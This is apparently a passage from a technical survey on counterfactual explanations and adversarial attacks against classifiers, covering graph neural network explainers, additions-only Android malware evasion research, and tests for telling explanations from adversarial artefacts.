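Attacking first makes sense in every case, because one successful attack proves that the fixed features are insufficient. De Palma and colleagues run a quick attack before each proof attempt. On the smaller networks, they gained much of their speed from a second attack, which starts from the previous near miss and changes only the newly freed features. Adding this second attack cut the average time on traffic signs from 275 to 55 seconds.

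An attack is enough to reject bad explanations or compare explanation methods. It is also the only practical test for most networks in use, which are too large to verify or contain parts that verifiers handle badly. The attack should be at least as strong as those in current robustness research, with many steps and starting points.

A proof is worth computing when someone will rely on the claim that the other features can't matter, and when the network is small enough for most queries to finish. The aircraft networks are a good example because they have only five inputs and a mistake would have serious consequences. The range the proof covers also has to match changes that could happen in practice, such as the known error of a sensor. A proof that covers brightness changes of 0.1% is of little use if the lighting varies by 20%.

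A report of either kind of test should give the distance measure, ε, the limits on each feature, and the size of the set relative to the whole input. For an attack, it should also give the algorithm, the number of steps and starts, and the smallest successful perturbation, described as an upper limit on the true minimum. If every attack failed, the accurate wording is "no attack succeeded", which is a weaker claim than "the set is sufficient".

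A report of a verifier's results should give the order of the features, the time limit, and separate counts of the features with counterexamples and those on which the verifier timed out. On the largest digit network, 249 of the 457 pixels in the average explanation were unresolved. Without that figure, a reader would assume the classifier needed all 457.

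## Searching graphs and other discrete inputs by addition and deletion

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations. Each edge is either present or absent, so "add" and "delete" have literal meanings and don't depend on a chosen baseline, as they do for images and measurements. The classifiers are usually graph neural networks (GNNs), which repeatedly combine each node's features with those of its neighbours. A GNN with three layers uses information from up to three steps away. Most of the explainers below deal with node classification, such as predicting a paper's topic in a citation network.

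In a network of drug interactions, a missing edge may mean that two drugs don't interact or that nobody has checked. Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that these networks are largely incomplete because testing every combination on patients would be dangerous and expensive. In their example, a classifier predicts that drugs A and B are safe together, but it would predict a reaction if A also interacted with C. If the patient already takes C, the doctor has a reason to investigate whether A and C interact.

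### Why explainers delete and attackers add

Early graph explainers looked for the part of a graph that supports a prediction, so they worked only with existing edges. Later methods that search for edits that change the predicted class kept this restriction. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) represents the graph as a table with a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and a 0 for every other pair, then multiplies each entry by a mask value of 0 or 1. Multiplying a 1 by 0 deletes an edge, but a 0 stays 0 whatever the mask, so the method can't add edges. On three artificial graphs, it changed between 61% and 93% of predictions and deleted fewer than three edges on average.

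Attackers mostly add edges rather than delete them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) found this preference, and found that the added edges usually connect nodes with different classes and very different features. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) found the same preference on every model it tested, including models with defences. *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces it to the way GNNs pass information along edges, because a link to a dissimilar node mixes that node's features into the target's. Adding edges can also be easier in practice. As *EDoG* (2022) notes, an author can easily add citations to her own paper but can't delete other people's citations of it.

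*ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified GNN that sums the contributions of a node's neighbours. Suppose a node's own features contribute 0.5 towards its class and each of its four neighbours contributes 1, for a score of 4.5. Deleting all four edges leaves a positive score of 0.5, so the class stays the same. If each new link to a node of another class contributes −2, adding three such links to the original graph lowers the score to −1.5 and changes the class.

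This result assumes that every existing neighbour supports the class and that a neighbour's contribution doesn't shrink as the node gains more neighbours. In real graphs, neighbours often support different classes, and common GNNs scale down each contribution as the number of neighbours grows. Deletions therefore work more often in practice than in the simplified model.

### The number of possible additions

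Additions are harder to search than deletions because there are so many more of them. Verma, Medya and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity*, note that possible deletions grow with the number of edges, while possible additions grow with the square of the number of nodes. Cora, a standard citation network, has 2,708 papers and 5,429 edges, which leaves about 3.7 million possible additions. For a search over two edits, there are about 15 million pairs of deletions and 6.7 trillion pairs of additions.

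Verma and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of edits that changes a node's class is NP-hard. Their method, INDUCE, uses reinforcement learning to choose one edit at a time. It considers adding edges only between the target node and nodes a few steps away. They tested it with and without additions on three artificial graphs, using a version that learns from some nodes and then explains others without retraining.

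| Graph | Failures, with additions | Average edits | Failures, deletions only | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0% | 2.3 | 36% | 1.7 |
| Tree-Grid | 0% | 4.7 | 16% | 6.4 |
| BA-Shapes | 3% | 4.4 | 41% | 3.4 |

Additions helped a great deal here, even though deletions alone could usually have worked. When Verma and colleagues retrained the method for each node, the deletions-only version never failed on the first two graphs and failed on only 7% of nodes in the third. Most of the failures in the table therefore seem to have occurred because the search missed a solution that existed.

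A larger search space can also make an explainer worse. Verma and colleagues modified CF-GNNExplainer so that its mask could add edges. The modified version failed on every node in two of the graphs, up from 49% and 10%. On the third graph, its average explanation changed more than 6,000 edges. They attribute this to the mask, which adjusts all the candidates at once instead of testing what each edit contributes.

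### A loan that no deletion can change

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the need for additions with a loan applicant called Alice. The applicants form a social network, and the model approves those with an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so the model rejects her. Deleting connections can only take her further from the threshold. Adding one would get her the loan, so the missing connection is a pertinent negative.

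A class-keeping search would not help Alice either. She would still be rejected if all her connections were deleted, so the smallest set of edges that keeps the decision is empty. She was rejected because of edges missing from the graph, and only a search that can add edges will find them.

### How ATEX-CF chooses its edits

ATEX-CF allows both additions and deletions, and uses an attack to narrow down the additions. It has six steps:

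1. List the possible deletions. These are the existing edges near the target, up to one step further away than the GNN has layers.
2. List the possible additions. An attack called GOttack proposes them. It learns which structural roles in the graph, such as the centre of a star, make a node most likely to change the target's class when the two are connected.
3. Give every candidate edge a number between −1 and 1, starting at 0. This is the signed mask. A value above 0.5 adds the edge, a value below −0.5 deletes it, and anything in between leaves it alone.
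4. Apply the edit budget, which is normally five. If more edits qualify, keep those with the largest values, ignoring signs.
5. Run the GNN on the edited graph, compute the loss and adjust the mask. Rounding to "add", "delete" or "leave" has no useful gradient, so the method calculates the adjustment as if there were no rounding. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the class has changed and the number of edits is stable, or until it runs out of iterations.
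6. Prune the result. Try undoing each edit, starting with the least important, and leave it undone if the class is still different.

The loss has three parts. One pushes the prediction away from the original class and switches off once the class changes. Another counts the edits. The third is a plausibility penalty, which adds up two kinds of change across the nearby nodes. For a node whose number of connections goes from d to d′, the first is

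|d′ − d| / (1 + d)

The second is the change in the node's clustering coefficient, the share of its pairs of neighbours that are connected to each other.

Zhang and colleagues say that their method links Alice to a realistic peer rather than to a billionaire, which they consider implausible, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. Going from three connections to four adds 1/4 to the penalty for Alice. Linking her to a peer who also has three connections adds another 1/4, but linking her to a billionaire with 99 connections adds only 1/100, so this part of the penalty favours the billionaire. The clustering part may favour the peer, especially if the peer already knows Alice's contacts. Neither part depends on income. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such general penalties don't capture rules specific to a field, such as that a paper can't cite a later one.

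Pruning reduced the average explanation on Cora from 1.71 edits to 1.62. The algorithm as printed makes only one pass, so an edit that was necessary when tested could become unnecessary after later edits are undone. A second pass would catch such edits.

ATEX-CF changes only edges. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) presents XPlore, which can also change the features of the nodes.

### How it compares with other methods

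Zhang and colleagues compared ATEX-CF with seven explainers and two attacks on six datasets. They ranked the methods on five measures: how many predictions changed, how far the original class's probability fell, the number of edits, plausibility and running time. ATEX-CF had an average rank of 2.40, compared with 4.67 for the next best, CF-GNNExplainer. It came first in 20 of the 30 rankings but was among the slower methods. These are some of the results on Cora:

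| Method | Predictions changed | Additions | Deletions | Plausibility (0 to 1) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATEX-CF | 72% | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 7.3 s |
| C2Explainer | 61% | 0.58 | 1.37 | 0.68 | 8.3 s |
| GOttack | 53% | 4.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.2 s |
| Nettack | 53% | 3.86 | 1.14 | 0.13 | 3.4 s |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 49% | 0 | 1.70 | 0.64 | 10.2 s |
| INDUCE | 17% | 1.50 | 1.16 | 0.27 | 0.9 s |

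The overall rank slightly overstates how well ATEX-CF performs. The plausibility score uses the same formula as the penalty that ATEX-CF minimises, and the attacks rank low on size because they always use all five edits. The share of predictions changed is a fairer measure. ATEX-CF changed the largest share on five of the six datasets, but on Tree-Cycles it changed 58% and C2Explainer changed 74%.

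On the loan data, ATEX-CF changed 68% of predictions and CF-GNNExplainer changed 45%. Deletions can't help someone like Alice, but they can turn an approval into a denial. ATEX-CF's explanations on this dataset averaged 0.89 deletions and 0.38 additions.

Results for deletions vary widely between studies. CF-GNNExplainer changed the class of every Cora paper that Villia and colleagues tried, compared with 49% in the table above. Each team trained its own networks, and Zhang and colleagues allowed at most five edits. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that CF-GNNExplainer failed on 226 of 280 correctly classified Cora papers. They present this as support for their theory that deletions often can't change the class. But one method's failure doesn't show that no deletion works, and the results from Villia and colleagues suggest that a different setup can find many more deletions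 that do.

Deletions alone do much worse when classifying whole graphs. On three real datasets, Villia and colleagues found that CF², which only deletes edges, changed between 1% and 22% of predictions. D4Explainer, which can also add edges, changed between 82% and 90%, but it made 8 to 10 edits on average, compared with about two for CF². They describe ATEX-CF but didn't test it, and no method they tested was best on every measure.

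### Making additions more expensive

Adding an edge may be harder in real life than deleting one, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the user set a cost C for each addition, while a deletion costs 1:

C × additions + deletions ≤ budget

They tested this on Cora with a budget of 20.

| Cost of an addition | Predictions changed | Average additions | Average deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
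| 1 | 70% | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.61 | 1.19 |
| 15 | 69% | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 54% | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 21 | 42% | 0 | 1.78 |

The amount of budget an addition uses has little effect until it nearly equals the whole budget. When an addition uses 15 units, the search can still combine one addition with five deletions. At 20, one addition uses the whole budget, so the search can make either one addition or only deletions. At 21, the search can't make any additions, and the share of changed predictions falls to 42%.

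With deletions only, ATEX-CF can still make up to 20 edits, and the average Cora paper has only four edges, so for many papers it could delete every edge and still have edits left. The 42% of predictions it changed therefore also depends on which deletions it considers, how well it searches them and how heavily it penalises edits, and is not an upper limit on what deletions can change. In the main comparison on Cora, CF-GNNExplainer changed 49% of predictions with at most five deletions, which suggests that ATEX-CF misses some deletions that would change a prediction.

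The quality of the proposed additions also matters. Zhang and colleagues replaced GOttack's proposals with those of another attack, Nettack, and with random ones. Together with a deletions-only run from the cost experiment, all on Cora with a budget of five, the results were:

| Source of possible additions | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| none (deletions only) | 43% |
| random | 46% |
| Nettack | 67% |
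| GOttack | 69% |

Allowing additions made almost no difference when the candidates were random. Nearly all the benefit came from having an attack choose them.

### Do attack edges resemble explanations?

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using an attack. They hypothesise that the edges a successful attack adds are highly similar to the counterfactual explanation of the original prediction, which is the smallest set of edits that changes that prediction.

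They couldn't test this directly, because most existing counterfactual explainers only delete edges. Instead, they attacked the graph and then ran GNNExplainer, which finds the part of a graph that supports the current prediction. For 280 papers in the Cora dataset, they compared that part with the edges the attack had changed.

| Measure | Attack succeeded (225) | Attack failed (55) |
|---|---|---|
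| Edit distance (lower means more similar) | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Shared structure (higher means more similar) | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Similarity of learned summaries (higher means more similar) | 0.80 | 0.39 |

This is weak support for the hypothesis. After a successful attack, the classifier predicts the wrong class largely because of the added edges, so any explainer that works at all should pick out some of them. The test shows that these edges help explain the new prediction, but the hypothesis is about the original one. The test also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen edges, and the first two measures differ only modestly between successful and failed attacks.

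The accompanying proof has a similar gap. It relies on the fact that an attack and an explainer that are both guided by gradients pick the same edges, those with the steepest gradients. Two methods that share a ranking will agree, but this doesn't show that the ranking finds the smallest change. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an edge, whereas adding an edge changes its value from 0 to 1.

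Zhang and colleagues also assume that the effect of each edit never grows as other edits are added, and say that this makes the smallest explanation unique. The six-feature classifier is a counterexample. Its edits have additive effects, which satisfies the assumption, but it has 13 minimal contrastive sets.

ATEX-CF doesn't depend on the hypothesis being true, because it tests every result on the GNN. The attack only has to propose useful candidates, and the comparison with random candidates shows that the attack's are useful.

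*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) instead gets candidate edges from a model trained to predict which missing edges are likely in graphs of the desired class. The results may be more realistic because this model proposes edges that fit the data, rather than those that would most affect the classifier, as an attack does.

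### When attackers can only add

Some attackers avoid deletions because a deletion would break the object they want to disguise. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse et al., 2016) describes an attack on neural networks that detect malicious Android apps, using DREBIN, a collection of more than 120,000 apps, over 5,000 of them malware. Each feature records whether an app contains something, such as a request for a particular permission. The attack may only add features, and only in the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, so the modified app still does what its maker intended. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that an attack of this kind caused a DREBIN-trained network to misclassify up to 63% of malware samples.

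*OFEI* (2021) explains why adding to an Android app is safer than deleting from it. Deleting a permission can block the app's access to something it needs, and deleting a call to an Android function can stop the app from working. Adding a manifest entry doesn't affect existing functions. Adding code that never runs is also safe, and the detector still counts it because it only looks for certain strings.

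The restriction has exceptions, though. *StratDef* (2022) notes that an attacker can obfuscate a function call, which removes the feature the detector looks for but keeps the behaviour. *DMLDroid* (2025) generates disguised malware by adding or removing permissions and intents (requests for an action, often from another app). Over 95% of the modified apps still worked and kept their malicious behaviour. Whether an attacker can delete a feature therefore depends on the feature and on how the detector measures it.

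If an additions-only attack makes malware pass as safe by adding three harmless permissions, the detector originally flagged the app partly because it lacked them. As with any pertinent negative, this also means that the features already in the app aren't sufficient for a "malware" label. Such an attack can't succeed against a detector whose malware score never falls when an app gains a feature.

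The attack reveals much less about why the detector flagged the app, because it leaves every suspicious feature in place and so can't show which of them mattered. Finding that out requires a deletions-only or class-keeping search on the detector's list of features, which an analyst can run without producing a working app. The attack also adds only features that the attacker could add safely, and other absent features might affect the verdict more.

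## Telling an explanation from an adversarial artefact

Suppose an attacker gets malware past a detector by adding three harmless permissions. The class change shows the detector's engineer a weakness in the model, but it doesn't explain to the phone's owner why the app is dangerous. A class change is an adversarial artefact if it depends on a quirk of the model instead of a real difference between the classes. Researchers disagree about how to define the difference between an explanation and an artefact, and no single test catches every artefact.

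### Where researchers draw the line

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning in 2017, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They thought the two still differed, because attacks used unsuitable distance measures and the altered images did not show possible worlds.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept the equivalence and reject both differences. An attack and a counterfactual search both look for the closest input that gets another class, whichever distance measure they use. Other researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel. Such a change is sparse and easy to see, but nobody learns anything from it. Adversarial images can also still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them, so they are possible in the real world.

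Browne and Swift distinguish explanations from adversarial artefacts by what the changed features mean. "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000" is an explanation because people know what income is. The redness of one pixel doesn't explain why a classifier labels an image as a building. They conclude that explaining an image classifier requires finding units inside the network that stand for things people recognise, such as hubcaps. Such units seem to be the exception. One known unit, for example, responds to cats, foxes and cars.

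This is probably too pessimistic about images. One pixel means little, but a group of pixels can form a shape, like the line that turns a 3 into a 5. Freiesleben makes a similar objection, citing other methods that give meaningful explanations of images. Meaningful features also don't rule out an attack. Freiesleben notes that researchers have attacked models of tabular data by changing features that experts consider irrelevant.

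Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the true label. By his definitions, the model must misclassify an adversarial example, which only has to be within some chosen distance of the original, while a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, whatever its true label. A classifier that is always right would still have counterfactuals, since a search could find the 9 that looks most like a given 3, but it would have no adversarial examples because it never makes a mistake.

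Closeness to the original input matters because unnecessary changes mislead people. For example, a rejected loan applicant might need only a higher salary to be approved, with her gender making no difference. If the explanation changes both, she will think that gender played a part. Freiesleben considers closeness a less essential difference between explanations and adversarial examples than misclassification. An input can be both, because the closest input with a different class may be one that the model gets wrong.

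*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of the change to separate adversarial examples from explanations. Its training method searches for counterfactuals step by step and treats an intermediate result as an adversarial example if every feature has changed by less than ε. This rule is convenient in training because a program can apply it without knowing the altered input's true label. It is less suitable for judging a finished explanation, partly because an intermediate result may not have changed the class.

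A classifier isn't always mistaken when a small change alters its output, either. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves that, for any classifier of n-by-n-pixel images, nearly every image in every class but one can be moved to a different class by changing a number of pixels proportional to n, out of n² in total. This applies even to a classifier that is always right, so some small changes must alter the true class too.

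Other researchers distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the purpose of the change. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025), for instance, holds that people craft adversarial examples to harm a model and counterfactuals to understand it. Freiesleben objects that a definition shouldn't depend on anyone's intentions, since an applicant might want a counterfactual in order to deceive the bank.

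Three cases show how the definitions differ. The last column assumes a limit of 0.1 on the change to each feature.

| Changed input | True label | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 3 with a white line added, classified as a 5 | not adversarial, since it is now a 5 | not adversarial, if the reader sees a line | not adversarial |
| a 0 with white dots around it, classified as a 5 | adversarial, since it is still a 0 | adversarial, since the dots mean nothing | not adversarial |
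| a loan application that falsely lists two more pets | adversarial, if the bank was right to refuse | not adversarial, since people know what a pet is | depends on how the pets are scaled |

When there is a true label, it is the best guide because it separates the model's mistakes from its correct answers. Meaning matters when someone has to use the explanation. An engineer may want to know about the pets because the model shouldn't count them.

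### Why both searches agree on a linear score

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares the algorithms instead of the definitions. It shows that some well-known attacks and explanation methods give the same answer when the score is linear.

Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of feature weights, and let s be the score that the search wants to reach. The method of Wachter and colleagues minimises

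(f(x + δ) − s)² + λ‖δ‖₂²

where λ sets the penalty on the size of the change. The solution takes three steps:

1. Write m = s − f(x) for the missing score. The first term becomes (w·δ − m)².
2. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so (w·δ − m)w + λδ = 0. This means that δ is a multiple of w.
3. Put δ = tw into that equation and solve for t, which gives t = m / (λ + ‖w‖₂²).

As λ shrinks towards zero, the change becomes

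δ = (s − f(x)) / ‖w‖₂² × w

DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest L2 change, uses the same formula with s = 0, the boundary between the classes. Carlini and Wagner's attack also moves the input along w, and its weight on the loss determines how far. With a suitable weight, it stops at the same point. Both attacks move along w because the points with score s form a flat surface perpendicular to w, so this is the shortest route to it.

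Pawelczyk and colleagues derive this formula incorrectly in their appendix. Step 3 has an extra factor of λ, which leads to a "best" λ that can be negative. The final formula is correct, but the method reaches it only in the limit as λ goes to zero.

In the six-feature classifier, w is (3, 1, 1, −3, −1, −1), so ‖w‖₂² is 22. The input scores 4.5. Both kinds of search bring the score to 0 by lowering a by 0.61 and b and c by 0.20 each, and raising d by 0.61 and e and f by 0.20 each. An attacker and an explainer who both measure distance by L2 therefore get the same answer, which changes all six features and mixes additions with deletions.

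### How similar the results are on real data

Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on real data. COMPAS describes 10,000 defendants and the task is to predict whether they should get bail. Adult describes 48,842 people and the task is to predict whether they earn over $50,000 a year. For each person, the team ranked the features by how much an attack changed them, did the same for an explanation method, and computed the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings. These are the averages for a small neural network:

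| Attack | COMPAS, gradient explanation | COMPAS, autoencoder explanation | Adult, gradient explanation | Adult, autoencoder explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (gradient) | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool (gradient) | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Natural adversarial examples (autoencoder) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The gradient explanation is Wachter and colleagues' method. The autoencoder methods search the compressed representations of inputs that an autoencoder learns, which keeps the results closer to real data. Across both datasets and both types of model, the highest correlations were between 0.90 and 1.00, always for two methods from the same family. A method's results therefore depended more on how it searched than on whether its designers called it an attack or an explanation.

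The agreement between the two autoencoder methods is unsurprising, because Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the methods solve the same problem when every feature may change and both use the same generator. The experiment met both conditions.

The experiments used only tabular data and let every feature change, even though practical explanation methods usually forbid changes to features such as age. The proofs for the gradient methods apply to a neural network only where a straight line approximates its score well, and the methods' answers are most alike for inputs near the class boundary. Two methods can also agree perfectly on which features to change whether or not the changed input is misclassified, so the correlations are evidence that the searches are similar but can't be used to identify which results are artefacts.

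### Why additions can be artefacts too

An additions-only search can still produce faint noise, because the noise can consist entirely of additions. Suppose a digit has 600 black background pixels and a linear classifier gives each a weight of 0.1, with 300 counting for the original class and 300 against it. The original class leads by 0.9. Brightening each of the 300 pixels that count against it by 1/30 lowers the lead by 1 and changes the class. Each change is about eight of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image, so a person would hardly notice. The restriction makes no difference on the background, because an unconstrained attack couldn't darken black pixels either.

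The penalty on size doesn't reliably prevent this. Turning ten of those pixels fully white also lowers the lead by 1, and both changes have an L1 size of 10. The squared L2 penalty is 10 for the white pixels but only 0.33 for the faint noise, so the combined penalty in CEM favours the noise. In a real network some pixels have more influence than others, and the L1 term tends to select those. The result may be a few bright dots, which are easier to see but no more meaningful. Freiesleben shows an example where a classifier labels a 0 with scattered dots around it as a 5.

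CEM's optional autoencoder penalty makes such patterns less likely but doesn't rule them out. Deletions can also produce artefacts, as shown by the photographs and questions that were reduced to meaningless subsets but still got the same prediction. A separate check is therefore necessary whether the search allows additions, deletions or both.

### Is the changed input realistic?

One check is to compare the changed input with real examples of its new class. If it is far from all of them, the same objection applies as to masked images: the result is true of the model but reveals little about how the model handles ordinary inputs.

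*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) makes this criticism of CEM, whose explanations can be mathematically valid without being realistic. It instead proposes showing the nearest training example with a different label. This example is a real case, but it usually differs from the input more than necessary. Its label is also the one recorded in the training data, so the model might give it the same class as the input.

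Unrealistic results often come from treating features as independent. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) describes how methods that do this change isolated features and ignore the relations between them, which can make even a small change fragmented and implausible.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, still use an adversarial attack. Like Luss and colleagues, they search over the numbers that a generative model turns into an image, instead of over pixels. They follow the classifier's gradient until the score reaches the target.

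They tried this on handwritten digits with a network that was 97% accurate and a generative model that used 64 numbers per image. The search turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending its left prong, and a 0 into an 8 by squeezing the middle and adding a bar. When the network misclassified a 6 as a 0, the search lengthened the stroke at the top left until the network classified the image as a 6.

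These changes are much easier to understand than noise, but Goldwasser and Hooker didn't compare the method with a wide range of others. The search doesn't penalise distance, so it may change more than necessary. The generative model can also make a change look sensible even when the classifier would have accepted a much cruder version.

An input can be realistic and still be an artefact. Freiesleben argues that the most dangerous adversarial examples are realistic inputs that happened to be missing from the training data.

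### Did the true label change too?

A more direct check is to show the changed input to people who haven't seen the model's answer. If they still give it the original label, the model has made a mistake, and the input is an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition. Such an example may help an engineer repair the model, but it doesn't show what distinguishes the classes in reality. If people can't give the input any label, it has no true label, so it doesn't count as misclassified and only the other tests apply.

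*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports an experiment of this kind with human raters. Small changes designed to fool ordinary networks barely affected how people classified the images, but changes designed with networks trained to resist attacks had a large effect. With an L2 limit of 30 on the change, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. A small change can therefore alter what people see, which is another reason not to use size to tell an explanation from an artefact.

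This test works well for digits and animals but not for many decisions about people. Browne and Swift point out that when a bank or court acts on a prediction, the prediction determines the outcome, so there is no independent truth to compare it with. Nobody can tell by looking at an altered loan application whether it truly belongs in the accepted class. The closest substitute is to check whether similar past applicants repaid their loans.

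### Does the change work on another model?

Another test is to train a second model on the same data and give it the changed input. If the second model doesn't change its answer, the result probably depends on an accident of the first model's training. The explanation may still be accurate for the first model, but it is a poor basis for advice, because banks retrain their models and an applicant may need years to raise her income.

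Black (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, tested whether counterfactuals still work after retraining a deep network with very small differences, such as new random starting weights or one missing training example. They often failed. Changing the input more, as earlier work on simpler models had recommended, didn't reliably help. The counterfactuals that still worked tended to be in regions where the network was confident and its output changed slowly.

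*Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) measures the trade-off between the effort a change requires and its chance of working on a future model. The chance was lower for neural networks than for simpler models, and raising it close to 100% could require considerably more effort.

If a change to the input also alters a second model's prediction, that is only weak evidence that the change is meaningful. Many adversarial examples transfer between models, and attackers exploit this by designing an attack on a copy of a model they can't access. If two models learned the same misleading pattern from the same data, an artefact based on that pattern will work on both.

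### Does it survive small changes to the input?

To test stability, the judge can make the same change to a slightly different input and see whether it still changes the class, or rerun the search on that input and see whether it finds a similar explanation.

If the same change fails when repeated, the changed input is very close to the class boundary. This is true of every closest counterfactual, so it doesn't by itself indicate an artefact. In the six-feature example, the smallest L2 change, of size 0.96, brings the score exactly to 0, where a tiny further change can decide the class. A change of size 1.17 brings the score to −1, and then no shift of the input smaller than 0.21 can undo it. The confidence margin κ has the same effect in CEM. Freiesleben's demand for maximum closeness therefore conflicts with stability, and a user has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

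If the search returns a different answer after a slight change to the input, two nearly identical people may get different advice. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) describes research showing that someone can deliberately train a model so that a tiny change to the input leads gradient-based searches to a drastically different counterfactual. They could use this to give one group worse advice than another. But an unstable answer isn't always suspicious. On the six-feature input, keeping any one of a, b or c alone preserves the class, so a search could correctly return a different one of them after a slight change.

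Sometimes no stable advice exists. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) proves that no advice can work for everyone similar to an applicant if someone sufficiently similar to her cannot get a better decision.

### What happens on an adversarially trained model?

Adversarial training teaches a model to correctly classify inputs that an attack has altered. At each training step, an attack looks for the small change to each example that most increases the model's error, and the model learns from the altered version. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) notes that attacks on models without such defences often produce imperceptible noise.

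The test is to run the same search on an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. If the search produces noise on the ordinary model and a recognisable shape on the adversarially trained one, it can find meaningful features, but the ordinary model also responds to patterns that people don't notice. The shape explains the adversarially trained model, so it can't be used to explain the ordinary one.

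Roberts and Tsiligkaridis (2020), in *Ultrasound Diagnosis of COVID-19*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on 3,119 frames from 195 lung ultrasound videos. The networks classified each frame as COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia or healthy. Changes found on the ordinary networks were mostly diffuse, while those found on the adversarially trained networks were more focused, and some of these added the pocket-like features common in images of bacterial pneumonia.

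Roberts and Tsiligkaridis call their results pertinent negatives and pertinent positives, but both searches could brighten and darken pixels. For a correct prediction, their pertinent positive is a change that makes the network more certain. They never tested whether part of the image was enough by itself to produce the prediction. They judged a handful of pictures by eye and left getting feedback from radiologists to future work.

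The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images. For COVID-19, it fell from 82.6% to 78.1% in one network and from 86.0% to 81.5% in the other. A hospital might not accept this loss of accuracy in return for clearer explanations.

The benefit of adversarial training may not extend beyond images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that robust features in other kinds of data don't match human perception in the same way, and that adversarial training can even make explanations less faithful.

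Adversarial training can also make advice harder to follow. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, found that people need to make larger changes to get a better decision from adversarially trained models, and that explanation methods less often find a change that works. Their experiments are better evidence for this than their theory, which repeats the extra factor of λ from the work by Pawelczyk and colleagues. Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, found that an adaptive form of the training improved robustness with little effect on the size of the changes needed, so robustness need not make advice harder to follow in this way.

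### Training a model to give better counterfactuals

Altmeyer and colleagues build the search for explanations into training. Their method, counterfactual training, repeats these steps:

1. Choose some training examples, give each a random target class and search for a counterfactual by following the gradient.
2. Compare each finished counterfactual with a real example of the target class. Adjust the model to raise the target class's score for the real example and lower it for the counterfactual.
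3. Take the intermediate results that are still within ε of the original and train the model to give them the original label.

The second step makes unrealistic counterfactuals less likely to succeed. The third is a form of adversarial training that needs no separate attack. Users can also mark features such as age as unchangeable, which generally makes the model rely on them less.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on nine datasets. The table covers the five that aren't synthetic. "Realism" is the average distance between the counterfactuals and real examples of the target class. "Cost" is the size of the change when some features are protected. "Success" is the share of searches that reached the target class with no features protected.

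| Data | Distance from real examples | Cost | Success, ordinary training | Success, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult incomes | no clear change | no clear change | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100% | 94% |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 100% | 100% |

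The counterfactuals became modestly more realistic on four of the five datasets. The largest improvement, 59%, was on synthetic data arranged in circles. A second measure, which compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the real data, improved more on the four tabular datasets, but its results on digits were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

The improvement on credit card data may be partly a selection effect, because Altmeyer and colleagues measured realism only for counterfactuals that reached the target class, and over a quarter of the searches on the new model failed. They argue that the training removes easy, adversarial solutions and that longer searches would succeed more often, but an applicant whose search fails still gets no explanation.

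The gain in robustness was clearer. Under attacks that changed each feature by up to 0.1, the accuracy of some ordinary models fell almost to zero, while models with counterfactual training stayed much more accurate. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially.

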